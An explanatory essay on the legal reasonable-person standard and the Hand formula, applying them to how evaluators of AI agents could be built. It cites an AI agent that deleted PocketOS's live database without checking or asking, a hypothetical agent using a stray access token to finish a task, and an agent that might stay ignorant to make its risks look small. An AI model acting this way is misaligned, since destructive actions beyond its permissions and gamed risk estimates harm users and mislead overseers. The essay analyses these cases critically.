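Critics of the descriptive reading object that if reasonable conduct is average conduct, nobody is liable for an accident caused by a common kind of carelessness, and someone who acts on a widespread racist belief has acted reasonably. American courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper* in 1932 that even a universal practice can be negligent. The average person is also an odd standard. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in a US Supreme Court case about a seventeen-year-old suspect, observed that the statistically average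 person was a working, married, 35-year-old white woman with a high school degree.

Tobia points out that a descriptive standard must also specify whether it is based on what people do or on what people believe others do. Jurors who have never seen a survey of engineers can rely only on what they believe engineers do.

### The ideal as the standard

Reed's refusal to hear from passengers on the Clapham omnibus is perhaps the plainest judicial statement of the normative reading. He quoted an earlier judge, Lord Radcliffe, who called the reasonable man only "the anthropomorphic conception of justice" and said the court itself must be that man's spokesman. The other four judges agreed. But Reed was using the reasonable man as an analogy in a dispute over a public contract. He stated a general principle about hypothetical people and didn't have to decide what evidence a court should hear about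 ordinary carelessness.

The underlying reason, according to the legal theorist Peter Westen, is that average people sometimes think and behave very differently from how their society believes they should, and are held responsible when they do. Theorists who agree with him define the ideal in different ways, some by costs and benefits and others by fair terms between free and equal people. John Gardner equates reasonable conduct with justified conduct, and thinks the law is deliberately no more specific than that. No rule could anticipate every consideration that might matter, so the law requires the fact-finder to weigh the ordinary reasons for and against what the defendant did.

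In "The Reasonable Person" (2012), Alan Miller and Ronen Perry argue that we cannot avoid this dispute by asking people what they think is reasonable and adopting their answer. They call an empirical definition of reasonableness "a logical impossibility". A puzzle that lawyers call the doctrinal paradox illustrates one difficulty. Suppose three people judge the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. They agree that it was careless only if it both should have suspected that the volume held live data and had a practical way to check.

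| | Should it have suspected? | Could it have checked? | Was it careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority answers yes to each question, which by their own rule makes the agent careless, yet a majority also finds that it was not careless. The verdict therefore depends on whether one counts their conclusions or their reasons. A bigger survey wouldn't help if opinion divided in the same way. This problem arises when a standard rests on several connected judgments, as negligence does. For a single quantity, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give, the median view is at least well defined.

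The normative reading has difficulties too, especially outside negligence. One of Tobia's examples is the reasonable consumer in advertising law. A court that considered only what *ought* to mislead consumers, and ignored what does, would miss the purpose of the law. The problem is starker in criminal law. In many places, killing someone under provocation is manslaughter instead of murder if the provocation would have made a reasonable person lose control. An ideal person wouldn't kill however strong the provocation, so on a strictly normative reading nobody could use this rule. The rule makes sense only because ordinary people sometimes lose control.

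A normative theorist can reply that what people ought to do depends partly on what other people do. Drivers in Britain ought to keep left because everyone else does. Likewise, judges in a humane legal system might decide that the law ought to make allowances for ordinary weakness. On this view, a court can treat common behavior as one of the circumstances, like the weather, without letting it set the standard. Much of the evidence that hybrid theorists offer for their reading fits this version of the normative reading equally well.

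### Combining the two

Benjamin Zipursky, a scholar of negligence law, wrote in 2015 that reasonableness "involves a kind of judgment that is both normative and descriptive". He pointed out that courts do not ask whether the defendant did everything she could have done. Due care lies between the highest degree of diligence and gross negligence. A father who looks away from his toddler for two seconds in a playground has not been as careful as possible, but few people would call him negligent.

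A standard can be moderate without being hybrid, however. Tobia notes that a rule demanding 20 percent less care than the ideal would be moderate but would take no account of how people commonly behave. He describes three ways to combine common behavior with the ideal. A court could start from the ideal and relax it where people find it too hard to meet, start from common practice and correct it where it is seriously wrong, or treat both as evidence in every case. He defends the hybrid reading without choosing among the three.

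Part of his defense is historical. The journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in 1873 that public opinion was the opinion of "the bald-headed man at the back of the omnibus". A novel of the period contrasts the disreputable crowd on its way to the races with the clerk on the Clapham omnibus, who pays his bills and goes to bed before morning. So the man on the omnibus was both typical and sensible. If typical people were sensible, however, all three readings would have led to the same answer, and we can't learn from this history which reading a court should follow when typical people are not sensible.

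### Tobia's experiments

Tobia tested the readings on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. In the main experiment, 217 people answered questions about thirteen quantities that could matter in a legal dispute, such as how long a defendant waits for a criminal trial. One group estimated the average amount, a second gave the ideal amount and a third gave the reasonable amount. A fourth gave the "legally reasonable" amount after reading a passage that asked them to imagine being on a jury. The reasonable amounts should be close to the average if "reasonable" means common, close to the ideal if it means ideal, and between the two if the hybrid reading is right.

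For eleven of the thirteen quantities, the mean answer for what is reasonable lay between the means for what is average and what is ideal, with and without the jury passage. Tobia would have expected this for about a third of them by chance. Two smaller experiments used twenty everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day. The reasonable answer fell between the other two for seventeen of them without the jury passage and eighteen with it.

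Tobia's figures also make it possible to work out how much the ideal counted. Let *A* be the average, *I* the ideal and *R* the reasonable amount. If people blend the first two, giving the ideal a weight *w*, then

*R* = *wI* + (1 − *w*)*A*, so *w* = (*A* − *R*) / (*A* − *I*).

For the trial delay, *w* is (17.13 − 9.57) / (17.13 − 6.92), or 0.74. The table gives the weights for four of the quantities, calculated from the answers of the people who imagined being jurors.

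| | Average | Ideal | Legally reasonable | Weight on the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 74% |
| Loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighborhood | 29.9 | 10.5 | 13.2 | 86% |
| Percentage of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 12.8 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 61% |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 30.9 | 39% |

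The weight ranges from 39 to 86 percent across the eleven quantities where the answer fell in between. Tobia's theory does not specify the weight, and his results suggest that no single value would work.

Separate groups gave the three kinds of answer, so the means cannot show that any individual blended the average with the ideal. If six people in ten took "reasonable" to mean ideal and the other four took it to mean average, the group's mean would fall in between even though nobody blended the two. Tobia considers a different alternative, in which people disagree about the ideal and settle on the middle of the plausible ideals. He replies that answers about what is reasonable should then fall on both sides of the mean ideal, but they nearly always fell on the side of the average.

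The wording of some questions also influences the answers. In the smaller experiments, people put the legally reasonable amount to cheat on one's taxes at $247, between the amounts given as average ($605) and, oddly, ideal ($136). Asking for the reasonable amount of cheating presupposes that there is one. If Tobia had asked whether it is reasonable to cheat on your taxes, most people would presumably have said no.

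An experiment by Christopher Jaeger gives more direct evidence that common practice influences verdicts. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues describe it in *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025). Jaeger gave 99 US residents accounts of accidents and told them that either 10 or 90 percent of people in the defendant's position would have taken a precaution that the defendant had not. The percentage affected whether participants found the defendant negligent, but information about whether the precaution was worth its cost did not. Jaeger's instructions defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which may have led participants to rely on common practice, but real jury instructions often use the same phrase.

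### Ten countries

Tobia and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with 2,351 people in ten countries, using 33 questions and comparing medians instead of means. In nine of the countries, the legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for at least 85 percent of the questions. The same was true of a small group of Polish legal experts. In India, the figure was only 30 percent. Participants there put the ideal percentage of bullied schoolchildren above the average, so the questions may have been poorly translated or participants may not have read them carefully.

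These percentages include ties, though, which makes support for the hybrid reading look stronger. For example, Americans gave 24 hours as the average, ideal and reasonable notice from a landlord, and the researchers counted this as support. Without ties, Lithuania drops from 100 percent to just under half and India drops to zero, but the other countries stay above half. The samples were also uneven, because some teams paid a survey company while the Colombian team gave students extra credit.

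The amounts people considered reasonable differed a good deal between countries. Germans thought a landlord should give 48 hours' notice, twice the American figure, and Italians would put up with twenty loud events a year, compared with ten for Americans. The researchers warn against reading these differences as national attitudes because they recruited people so differently across countries. But even if everyone forms the judgment in the same way, people with different averages and ideals will reach different standards, so an evaluator built from their answers needs a rule about whose answers to use.

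Experts also seem to think reasonableness should reflect both what is common and what is good. In a survey of more than six hundred American law professors, 84 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that what is ordinary or customary should inform legal judgments of reasonableness, and 70 percent thought the same of what is good. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, reviews this research and concludes that the ordinary concept of reasonableness is an intermediate standard. He thinks the evidence counts against both a demanding moral reading and one based on costs and benefits.

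### Evidence from written language

Studies of how people write have found less support for the hybrid reading than studies that ask people questions. Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, collected Reddit comments in which "and" joins two adjectives, as in "a reasonable and careful driver". People tend to pair praise with praise and neutral words with neutral words, so the adjectives paired with a word suggest whether it expresses approval.

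Researchers trained a computer model to sort words into three classes. Evaluative words, such as "generous" or "cruel", express praise or criticism as part of their meaning. Descriptive words, such as "wooden", do not. Value-associated words, such as "rainy", are literally descriptive but usually have a good or bad association, which context can remove (a farmer in a drought is glad of a rainy day). The model classified 91 percent of the test examples correctly. It classed "reasonable" as evaluative in 53 percent of its uses, value-associated in 30 percent and descriptive in 17 percent. It classed "ordinary" as descriptive in 84 percent of uses and "prudent" in 74 percent, although judges use both words to explain "reasonable" to jurors.

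Baumgartner and Kneer conclude that the results favor the normative reading over the hybrid one. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that a hybrid word would behave like "rainy", which they acknowledge is only the most plausible way to make the hybrid reading precise. But a word can express approval every time it is used and still depend on what is common. To call someone generous is to praise her, yet how much she must give to count as generous depends partly on how much other people give. If "reasonable" works like "generous", Tobia could be right, and so could Baumgartner and Kneer. The classification is also rough, since it puts "unreasonable" mostly in a different class from "reasonable" and, strangely, treats "prudent" as a neutral description.

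Judges may use "reasonable" differently from laypeople. Julian Nyarko and Sarath Sanga (2022) compared legal texts with ordinary ones, using a statistical model that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. As Baumgartner and Kneer summarize the results, the words closest to "reasonable" in ordinary writing were "valid", "prudent" and "sensible", while for judges they were "rational", "justifiable" and "realistic". Nyarko and Sanga think laypeople's words refer to ideal conduct, while judges' words also cover conduct that is merely typical. Six words are thin evidence for this interpretation, and only "realistic" clearly suggests an allowance for how people behave. The results better support the claim that the two groups use the word differently, which counts against the assumption that the law simply borrows the ordinary concept.

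### Whether usage can settle the law

Even if the hybrid reading correctly describes ordinary usage, courts might have good reason to use a different standard. Tobia argued in 2018 that the ordinary meaning of "reasonable" gives courts at least some reason to apply it as a hybrid. He and his later co-authors say only that legal theorists should study the ordinary concept, and take no position on whether the law does or should follow it.

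Felipe Jiménez, a critic of this research, argues that legal officials are "in the driving seat" of legal concepts and that findings about laypeople support no direct conclusions about those concepts. Baumgartner and Kneer answer that laypeople often decide cases as jurors. Jurors receive little guidance on what "reasonable" means, so they have to rely on their own concept of it. That is a good answer for American courts, where juries decide many negligence cases. But British judges usually decide such cases without a jury, and Reed would presumably say that what the public means by the word is also irrelevant.

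Jurors' habits show what the law is in practice, but not whether it should stay that way. There are good reasons to keep the law close to ordinary usage. People can follow a standard they already understand, even before any court has applied it to a situation like theirs, and they have fair warning of what will get them into trouble. But these are reasons about what the law ought to do, and other considerations can outweigh them. For example, no court should excuse a taxpayer for cheating by only $247.

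Ordinary usage also contains mistakes, and surveys alone can't show which answers are mistaken. For example, people judge the same conduct as less reasonable when it happens to end badly. Psychologists usually call this a bias, and Tobia asks what concept of reasonableness would remain if researchers removed such biases. But Kneer thinks the effect is probably not a bias, in which case removing it would change the concept.

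### What an AI evaluator would inherit

A developer could build an evaluator by collecting human verdicts on AI outputs and training a model to predict the average verdict. Suppose the developer shows a thousand engineers an agent that used a stray access token to finish its task. If most of them would have done the same and see nothing wrong with it, the evaluator will approve of what the agent did.

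Training an evaluator on people's verdicts is still better than training it to copy what engineers do, because people often condemn things they do themselves. Tobia's participants thought the average wait for a trial was seventeen weeks but a reasonable wait was only about ten, so an evaluator fitted to their verdicts would be stricter than one fitted to what they believed was common. But a careless habit that nobody has recognized as careless will affect verdicts as much as conduct, and adding more raters from the same profession will only make the evaluator more confident that the habit is reasonable. The doctrinal paradox arises here too. An evaluator trained on the overall verdicts of Ann, Ben and Cal would pass the PocketOS agent, but one trained on their answers to the two separate questions would fail it.

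If the developer defines the evaluator by an ideal instead, someone has to state the ideal. Gardner's answer, that the conduct must be justified, suits a jury, which can weigh reasons for itself. It gives an engineer nothing to build. The developer could tell a language model to judge as an ideally careful engineer would, but the model would then have to work out the ideal from its training, much of which consists of what people have written about engineering. Common opinion would influence the verdicts without anyone having decided how much it should count. (Researchers have also put Tobia's questions to language models directly.)

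Tobia argues that the hybrid reading is less loose than it seems, because the answer must lie between the average and the ideal. But a developer who adopts it still has to state the ideal, and also has to find out what is common and decide how to weigh the two. The limits help little when common practice is far from the ideal. All of Tobia's questions were about quantities, which allow a compromise, and the limits help even less with yes-or-no acts, such as whether an engineer checks a volume before deleting it.

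Suppose that only one engineer in ten checks before deleting, although all of them should. An evaluator could give the ideal a value of 1 and common practice a value of 0.1, and require a check if the weighted average is above one half. With the weight that people gave the ideal for landlords' notice, the score is 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 0.1 = 0.45, so an agent that deletes without checking has acted reasonably. With the weight for loud football events, the score is 0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.1 = 0.87, so the same agent has been careless. The verdict changes only because the weight does. A developer who described such an evaluator as "balanced" would be hiding the most important decision, which is the choice of weight.

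A more promising approach is to ask why common practice should count. One reason is leniency, since it seems unfair to hold people liable for failing to do what hardly anyone manages, especially when they are tired or frightened. This reason is much weaker for AI systems, because an evaluator that rejects an output isn't punishing anyone, and a developer can often change a system's behavior more easily than a court can change a profession's. The other reason is that people rely on each other to behave in familiar ways, as Baker and Parameswaran's motorist and pedestrian do. This reason applies equally to machines, because a self-driving car that brakes where no human driver would may be hit from behind.

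An evaluator for AI could therefore count common practice where other people rely on it, and ignore it where it serves only as an excuse. Nobody relies on engineers to use stray tokens or delete volumes without checking, so in the PocketOS case the evaluator would ignore these habits, however common they were. This approach is the normative reading with common practice as one of the circumstances, so someone still has to say how much care is enough. The best-known test for this compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent.

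## Weighing the risk of harm against the burden of care

The test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines so that the tug could fetch a barge from the next pier. The lines gave way, all six barges drifted downriver, and a tanker's propeller made a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she dumped her flour and sank. Her bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the accident and later made up a story to explain his absence.

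The men from the tug had been careless. The harder question was whether the barge's owner had been careless too, in which case it would have to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Courts had decided earlier cases about absent bargees both ways. Judge Learned Hand explained that no general rule could cover them, because an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). He then put the idea in algebra. The owner is liable if

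B < PL.

Lawyers call this the Hand formula, although Hand put no numbers into it. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbor, but also that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, given the short January days and the wartime traffic. He left open whether custom should decide if a bargee must be aboard at night.

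Hand's definition of P doesn't quite fit his own case. The court thought the men from the tug would have ignored a bargee, so having one aboard would not have stopped the *Anna C* from breaking away, but it would have made her less likely to sink afterwards. Later writers therefore define P as the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of harm. L is the size of the loss if the harm happens, and B is the burden of the precaution, including money, time and lost benefits.

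### One precaution at a time

*The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a handout for law students, defines a precaution's benefit as the amount by which it reduces the expected cost of accidents, so a court has to decide what counts as a single precaution. In an example from *Accidents and Aggregates*, a ball leaves an unfenced cricket field seven feet ten inches above the ground and kills a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and reduced expected accident costs by $1,200, so the club looks negligent.

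But suppose the first six feet of fence would have cost $700 and saved $1,150. The top two feet would then have cost $300 and saved only $50. A reasonable club would have built a six-foot fence, and the ball would have cleared it. The club was careless to build nothing, but its carelessness didn't cause the death. Economists call this comparing costs and benefits at the margin, which means taking each further step only if it saves more than it costs.

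Assessing precautions as a group can also lead an evaluator to overlook a good one. A developer might show that the burden of asking users to confirm everything an AI agent does would outweigh the harm prevented. That would not excuse the developer from having the agent ask before it deletes something.

Suppose the agent can pause for confirmation before deleting a file, and the pause costs $2 of the user's time (B). If the pause removes a 0.1 percent chance of a $20,000 loss, PL is 0.001 × $20,000 = $20, and skipping the pause is unreasonable. If it removes only a 0.001 percent chance, PL is $0.20, and skipping it is reasonable. The pause breaks even when P equals B/L, which is one in ten thousand in this example.

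An agent that is allowed to skip the pause must still take cheaper precautions. If it can look up what the file contains for one cent, and this removes half of the 0.001 percent chance, the benefit is ten cents, so the agent must look. (The agent that deleted PocketOS's database neither looked nor asked.) Once it has looked, a pause can save only the remaining ten cents. Pausing also removes little risk if users see so many requests that they approve them without reading.

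Real cases seldom come with figures like these. Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025) describes an exception from 1988, in which a company called Zapata sued its bank for paying forged checks. The bank examined the signatures on only a small random sample of checks. Examining every check would have cost about $125,000 more a year and prevented few forgeries, if any. Zapata argued that the bank's savings were irrelevant, but the court disagreed and ruled for the bank. By the same reasoning, a developer could review a sample of its agent's actions if reviewing all of them would catch hardly any more mistakes.

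### Ten losses in a million

If the agent makes a million deletions at the lower risk, pausing every time would cost $2 million. Never pausing would lead to about ten losses, worth $200,000 in total. Users as a group would be $1.8 million better off without the pauses, but about ten people would lose $20,000 each.

Under the economic theory of negligence, which Richard Posner set out in 1972, whether conduct is reasonable depends only on whether it produces the largest total of benefits minus costs, regardless of who receives the benefits or bears the costs. The theory's main rival draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that people are free and equal, and that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. Kantian theorists conclude that imposing a significant risk on people who have not accepted it is wrong, even when the total benefits exceed the costs. Ernest Weinrib, one of the strictest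 of them, holds that the cost of avoiding a significant risk is irrelevant. On his view, insignificant risks are part of ordinary life, and nobody is liable for imposing them.

Whether the agent's policy fails the Kantian test depends on how the risk is spread. If the million deletions affect a million different people, each faces one chance in 100,000 of a loss, which a Kantian might well call insignificant. But if the agent works for a hosting company and makes 100,000 of the deletions among one customer's files, the chance that this customer suffers at least one loss is 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or about 63 percent. Pausing would still cost the hosting company $200,000 to prevent an expected loss of $20,000, so the economic theorist would skip it. The Kantian would say that the company may not save its own money by exposing a customer to such a risk. If the customer had knowingly agreed to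 do without confirmations for a lower price, the Kantian would no longer object.

The theories also disagree about small risks when avoiding them would be an even smaller burden. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an exceptional hit sent a cricket ball over a fence and into a quiet road, where it struck a woman. The House of Lords found for the club because the risk was so low. Lord Reid said that a court should consider how likely an injury was and how serious it would be, but not how hard it would have been to prevent. On that view, an agent whose mistakes were rare enough could skip even the one-cent look-up, which is hard to defend. Lord Reid himself seems to have seen the difficulty, since he suggested in a later case, *Wagon Mound No. 2*, that people should remove even a small risk if they can do so easily, though Weinrib thinks that suggestion was a mistake.

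Less strict Kantians give the burden some weight. On one version, people must take a precaution even if its burden is somewhat greater than the harm it would be expected to prevent, and may omit it only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to that harm.

Economic theorists can reply that burdens fall on people too. The $2 million represents a million small losses of people's time, and to ignore it is to treat those people as if they didn't matter. If the same users gain the time and bear the risk, each saves $2 in exchange for an expected loss of $0.20, and most would presumably accept that. Economic theorists can also object that "significant" is vague. Jaeger notes that no Kantian has yet put a number on it, whereas the Hand formula compares two definite quantities.

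The bargain is a good argument when the people who gain are also the people at risk. It doesn't help the hosting company's customer, who bears the risk while someone else saves the money. Nor does it help the ten people who lose. If skipping the pause was reasonable, negligence law gives them no compensation, even though the $2 million saved would cover their losses ten times over. Weil criticizes the formula for this reason in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, which fits his support for making AI developers pay for harm however careful they were.

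In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Emad Atiq proposes a compromise that compares burdens and losses person by person. His example is a lawsuit over a lighter that was not childproof. The plaintiff, Calles, argued that childproofing would have cost each buyer only cents, while a buyer with children faced an expected loss many times larger. A Jotwell review of the article, *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both*, welcomes the proposal as a way to keep balancing burdens against harms without making efficiency the only goal.

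Suppose that a thousand of the agent's million users keep no backups and that all ten losses fall on them. Each of the thousand then has a 1 percent chance of losing $20,000, an expected loss of $200. If the agent can tell who they are, the ordinary formula requires it to pause for them, since $2,000 worth of pauses prevents $200,000 of losses. If it can't, the ordinary formula lets it skip the pause for everyone. Atiq's approach would probably require a pause for everyone, because it costs no user more than $2 and spares some of them an expected loss of $200. But if all users faced the same risk, the pause would cost each of them $2 to prevent an expected loss of $0.20, and his approach would give the same answer as the ordinary formula.

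Other theorists think that reasonableness follows the norms of the community and that no formula can replace them. On this view, judges tell jurors so little about reasonable care because jurors are supposed to bring their community's expectations with them. Catharine Wells argues that jury verdicts have a "local objectivity" because jurors with different viewpoints have to agree. This view is closer to what courts do than either formula, but it's of limited use for a new technology. People don't yet have settled expectations about how often an AI agent should interrupt its user, as they do about drivers and landlords.

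### What mock jurors weigh

Economic and Kantian theorists have each said that their theory describes how jurors already decide cases. Jaeger tested this in five online experiments with 1,046 American adults. Each participant read one short case that stated B, P and L, and rated from 1 to 8 how far they agreed that the defendant was negligent. The low value of B was always below PL and the high value was always above it, so the formula's verdict depended only on B. If participants followed the formula exactly, changing P or L would make no difference to their ratings.

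In the first experiment, a farmer chose a cheaper method that could cause a landslide and destroy his neighbor's barn. The safe method cost either $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2 percent or 20 percent, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. The average rating was 5.9 when the safe method cost little more and 4.3 when it cost much more, so people paid attention to the cost. The rating was also higher when the landslide was likely (5.6) than when it was unlikely (4.7). The value of the barn made no difference.

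The table gives the effect sizes in all five experiments as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Case | Effect of B | Effect of P | Effect of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and landslide | 0.145 | 0.058 | Not significant |
| Man who built a cricket field beside a park without safety netting | 0.064 | 0.022 | 0.053 |
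| The same field, run by an organization | Not significant | 0.048 | Not significant |
| Farmer and landslide, with new figures | 0.034 | 0.099 | Not tested separately |
| The same, with the cost-benefit answer stated | 0.102 | 0.056 | Not tested separately |

The probability of harm (P) was the only factor that affected ratings in every experiment. The last experiment was meant to rule out the possibility that people wanted to apply the formula but were put off by the arithmetic. Even when participants read which method cost-benefit analysis favored, the probability of a landslide still affected their ratings. They were noticeably lenient only when safety was expensive and the landslide was also unlikely, a pattern that Jaeger compares to Lord Reid's position in *Wagon Mound No. 2*.

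Jaeger calls the extra effect of P Kantian, but it may also arise because the formula gives a yes or no answer, while participants gave ratings. Someone who thinks entirely in costs and benefits might still regard refusing to spend $9,000 to prevent an expected loss of $6,000 as a closer call than refusing to spend it to prevent an expected loss of $135 (the figures are from the last two experiments). That person's ratings would rise with P even when the formula's answer stayed the same.

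But they should rise just as much with L. In the first experiment P and L both varied by a factor of a hundred, and only P had an effect. This is the best evidence that probability has a special weight. It isn't conclusive, because L had a larger effect than P in the second experiment. Jaeger also points out that people generally dislike a likely small loss more than an unlikely large one with the same expected value, so the extra weight on P may have little to do with respect for other people's freedom.

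Neither theory explains most of how participants judged negligence. B, P and L together never accounted for more than 21 percent of the variation in ratings. In the second experiment, 69 percent of participants found the defendant negligent for not spending $14,400 on netting to prevent an expected $6 of harm. They may have blamed him because he knew about the risk, or because they thought that whoever causes an injury should pay for it.

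Jaeger lists several limitations. The participants read brief descriptions with nothing at stake, and decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury. They were more often female and more educated than Americans in general. The cases covered a few situations, all with complete information and none with a risk of death. The effect of B may also overstate how much people weigh costs and benefits, because some participants may think that anyone who can easily avoid a risk should do so, without comparing the burden with the risk.

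Earlier experiments give more reason to doubt that the formula describes how jurors judge. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) compared the influence of cost-benefit information with that of custom in four experiments. The first, with 99 participants, is the one Tobia and his co-authors describe. The second, with 111 participants, used a much larger economic difference, so that a precaution cost either nine times as much as it would save or a ninth as much. The cost-benefit information still had no detectable effect.

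Over those two experiments, participants found negligence in 66.5 percent of cases when the precaution was worth its cost and in 63.3 percent when it was not. Over all four, they found negligence in 77.3 percent of cases when 90 percent of people would have taken the precaution, and in 50.5 percent when only 10 percent would have. The partial eta squared for custom was 0.280 in the first experiment and 0.121 in the second, compared with 0.023 and 0.001 for the economic information. Perceived negligence seemed to rise fairly steadily with the share of people who would have been more careful, with no clear jump at one half. (Yonathan Arbel has since tested whether language models reproduce lay judgments of negligence.)

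Jaeger warns that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, and cost did matter in most of the later experiments, whose cases gave no information about custom. People may give less weight to costs when they are told what others do. When someone uses human verdicts to build an evaluator, raters who learn how other AI systems behave may therefore stop asking whether a precaution was worthwhile.

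### What an evaluator's author has to decide

Someone who wants an evaluator to weigh risks has to choose the weights. One way to write the rule is to require a precaution whenever

B < *k*PL.

Setting *k* to 1 gives the Hand formula, and a higher value gives the milder Kantian view that people should accept a burden of precaution greater than the expected harm it prevents. In the example with the lower risk, the agent has to pause if *k* is above 10. A strict Kantian would leave out the burden, B, and reject any risk above a fixed limit that the people exposed to it have not accepted.

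Copying the weights from human verdicts could give absurd results. Most of the participants who considered the $14,400 netting wanted the defendant to spend 2,400 times the expected harm. If *k* were above 2,400, the agent would have to pause over a one in 24 million chance of a $20,000 loss. Asking people for their weights is no better. In the first three experiments of 2025, participants said that B, P and L had influenced them about equally, which was true in only one of the three. Somebody has to choose *k* and defend the choice, and the defense may be unpopular. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors often punished companies for weighing safety against cost.

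The author also has to decide whose losses count. Legal scholars still disagree about whether L includes harm to the defendant, and whether B includes burdens that a precaution places on other people. For an AI agent, the $2 represents the user's time, but the files may belong to the user's customers. If the evaluator learns from users' approval, it will count every interruption but miss many of the losses to other people. The evaluator also needs a rule about consent, since a user can accept a risk to their own files but not to a stranger's.

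Risk can be counted per act or per deployment. The choice does not change the Hand formula's result for the pause, because a million acts multiply the burden and the expected loss equally, but it greatly affects a limit on P. If mistakes are independent, a 0.001 percent chance of loss from one deletion becomes a chance of over 99.99 percent of at least one loss in a million deletions. A limit on the risk of each act would therefore permit nearly everything a widely used system does, while a limit on the chance that anyone gets hurt would forbid nearly all of it. A more sensible limit would apply to the total risk that a deployment imposes on each person.

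Jaeger suspects that jurors are sensitive to this framing too. If a design gives each of 100,000 users an extra 0.1 percent chance of injury a year, the manufacturer's lawyer will mention the percentage and the plaintiff's lawyer the hundred annual injuries. In a lawsuit over McDonald's hot coffee, jurors were reportedly troubled when the company's expert made light of seven hundred complaints over a decade.

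Counting losses per deployment does change the formula's result for precautions that a developer pays for only once. Suppose that $150,000 of extra training would prevent all ten losses. The expected loss from a single deletion is only $0.20, which cannot justify that expense. Over the whole deployment, however, the training costs less than the $200,000 it saves, so omitting it is unreasonable. An evaluator that sees one output at a time can therefore approve every decision an agent makes and miss the developer's failure to train the agent better.

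All of these rules also need a value for P, which depends on what the person estimating it knows. An agent that has not checked what a file contains might put the chance of a serious loss at one in a million, when anyone who had looked would expect that loss. If the evaluator accepts the agent's own estimate, the agent can make its conduct count as reasonable by staying ignorant. The evaluator therefore has to use a hypothetical person's estimate, and someone must decide what that person knows.

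## Deciding what the hypothetical person is like and what they know

The reasonable person is a careful person placed in the defendant's circumstances, so courts have to decide which facts about the defendant count as circumstances. They count blindness, but the court in Vaughan v. Menlove refused to count the defendant's poor judgment. This choice can decide a case by itself, because a hypothetical person who shared all of the defendant's traits would have done what the defendant did.

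### Traits that count

A blind man has to take the care that a careful blind person would take. He isn't expected to see a hole in the pavement, but he may have to take extra precautions, such as using a cane, and he is negligent if he drives a car at all. Courts treat other lasting physical disabilities the same way.

Courts compare a child with a careful child of about the same age. In *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two fifteen-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers at school when a ruler shattered and a splinter flew into one girl's eye. The English Court of Appeal found no negligence, because an ordinary fifteen-year-old would not have foreseen the injury. Gardner's *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person* offers two explanations for this allowance. Childhood may be a role with its own standards, as a trade is, or adults may wish that children met adult standards but excuse them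 because they often can't. Gardner suspects the law contains something of both.

An emergency changes the situation the reasonable person faces, but not how careful that person is. In a New York case of 1941, an armed robber jumped into a taxi, and the driver braked hard and leapt out. The cab rolled on and injured a mother and her two children. The court found that the driver was not negligent, because a careful driver with a gun pointed at him has no time to weigh the options. Drivers get no such allowance if they caused the emergency through their own carelessness, for example by following a truck too closely.

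Special skill raises the standard. People must use whatever extra knowledge they have, and anyone who takes on skilled work must do it as well as the work requires. When an English householder fitted a door handle that later came off in a visitor's hand, the court compared him with a reasonably competent carpenter. (He passed.)

However, courts refuse to make the reasonable person clumsy, forgetful or hot-tempered because the defendant is. Much of this pattern makes sense if one asks whether someone with the trait could still be careful. A blind person can be careful in her own way, but a hypothetical person who is as careless as the defendant can't be used to test whether the defendant was careless.

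Gardner describes how English judges ran into this problem in murder cases. When asking whether a reasonable man might have lost control under provocation, they kept giving him more of the killer's own traits, until they faced the prospect of "the reasonable schizophrenic, the reasonable obsessive, and the reasonable psychopath". According to The Appeal's *The Reasonable Person Looks a Lot Like Law Enforcement. Will That Change?*, Australian courts did much the same in the 1980s, before the country's High Court ended the practice in 1990.

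### The learner driver

The leading case on inexperience is *Nettleship v Weston* (1971). Mr Nettleship was giving Mrs Weston, a friend, her third driving lesson when she failed to straighten the wheel after a corner, mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post, breaking his kneecap. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent and experienced driver, which no one could meet on a third lesson. Mr Nettleship recovered only half his damages because the court thought him partly to blame.

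PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*, a teaching summary, quotes Lord Denning's view that a uniform standard "eliminates the personal equation". A pedestrian needs the same protection whoever is driving. Denning also acknowledged that the learner, Mrs Weston, was not morally at fault, and that judges hold drivers liable partly because drivers carry insurance. Insurance is a good reason to make the insurer pay, but it has little to do with whether she drove reasonably.

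The rule is harder to defend when the injured person is the instructor, who knew how inexperienced the learner was. In *Cook v Cook* (1986), the High Court of Australia lowered the standard that an unskilled driver owes to a supervising passenger. It returned to one standard for all drivers in 2008.

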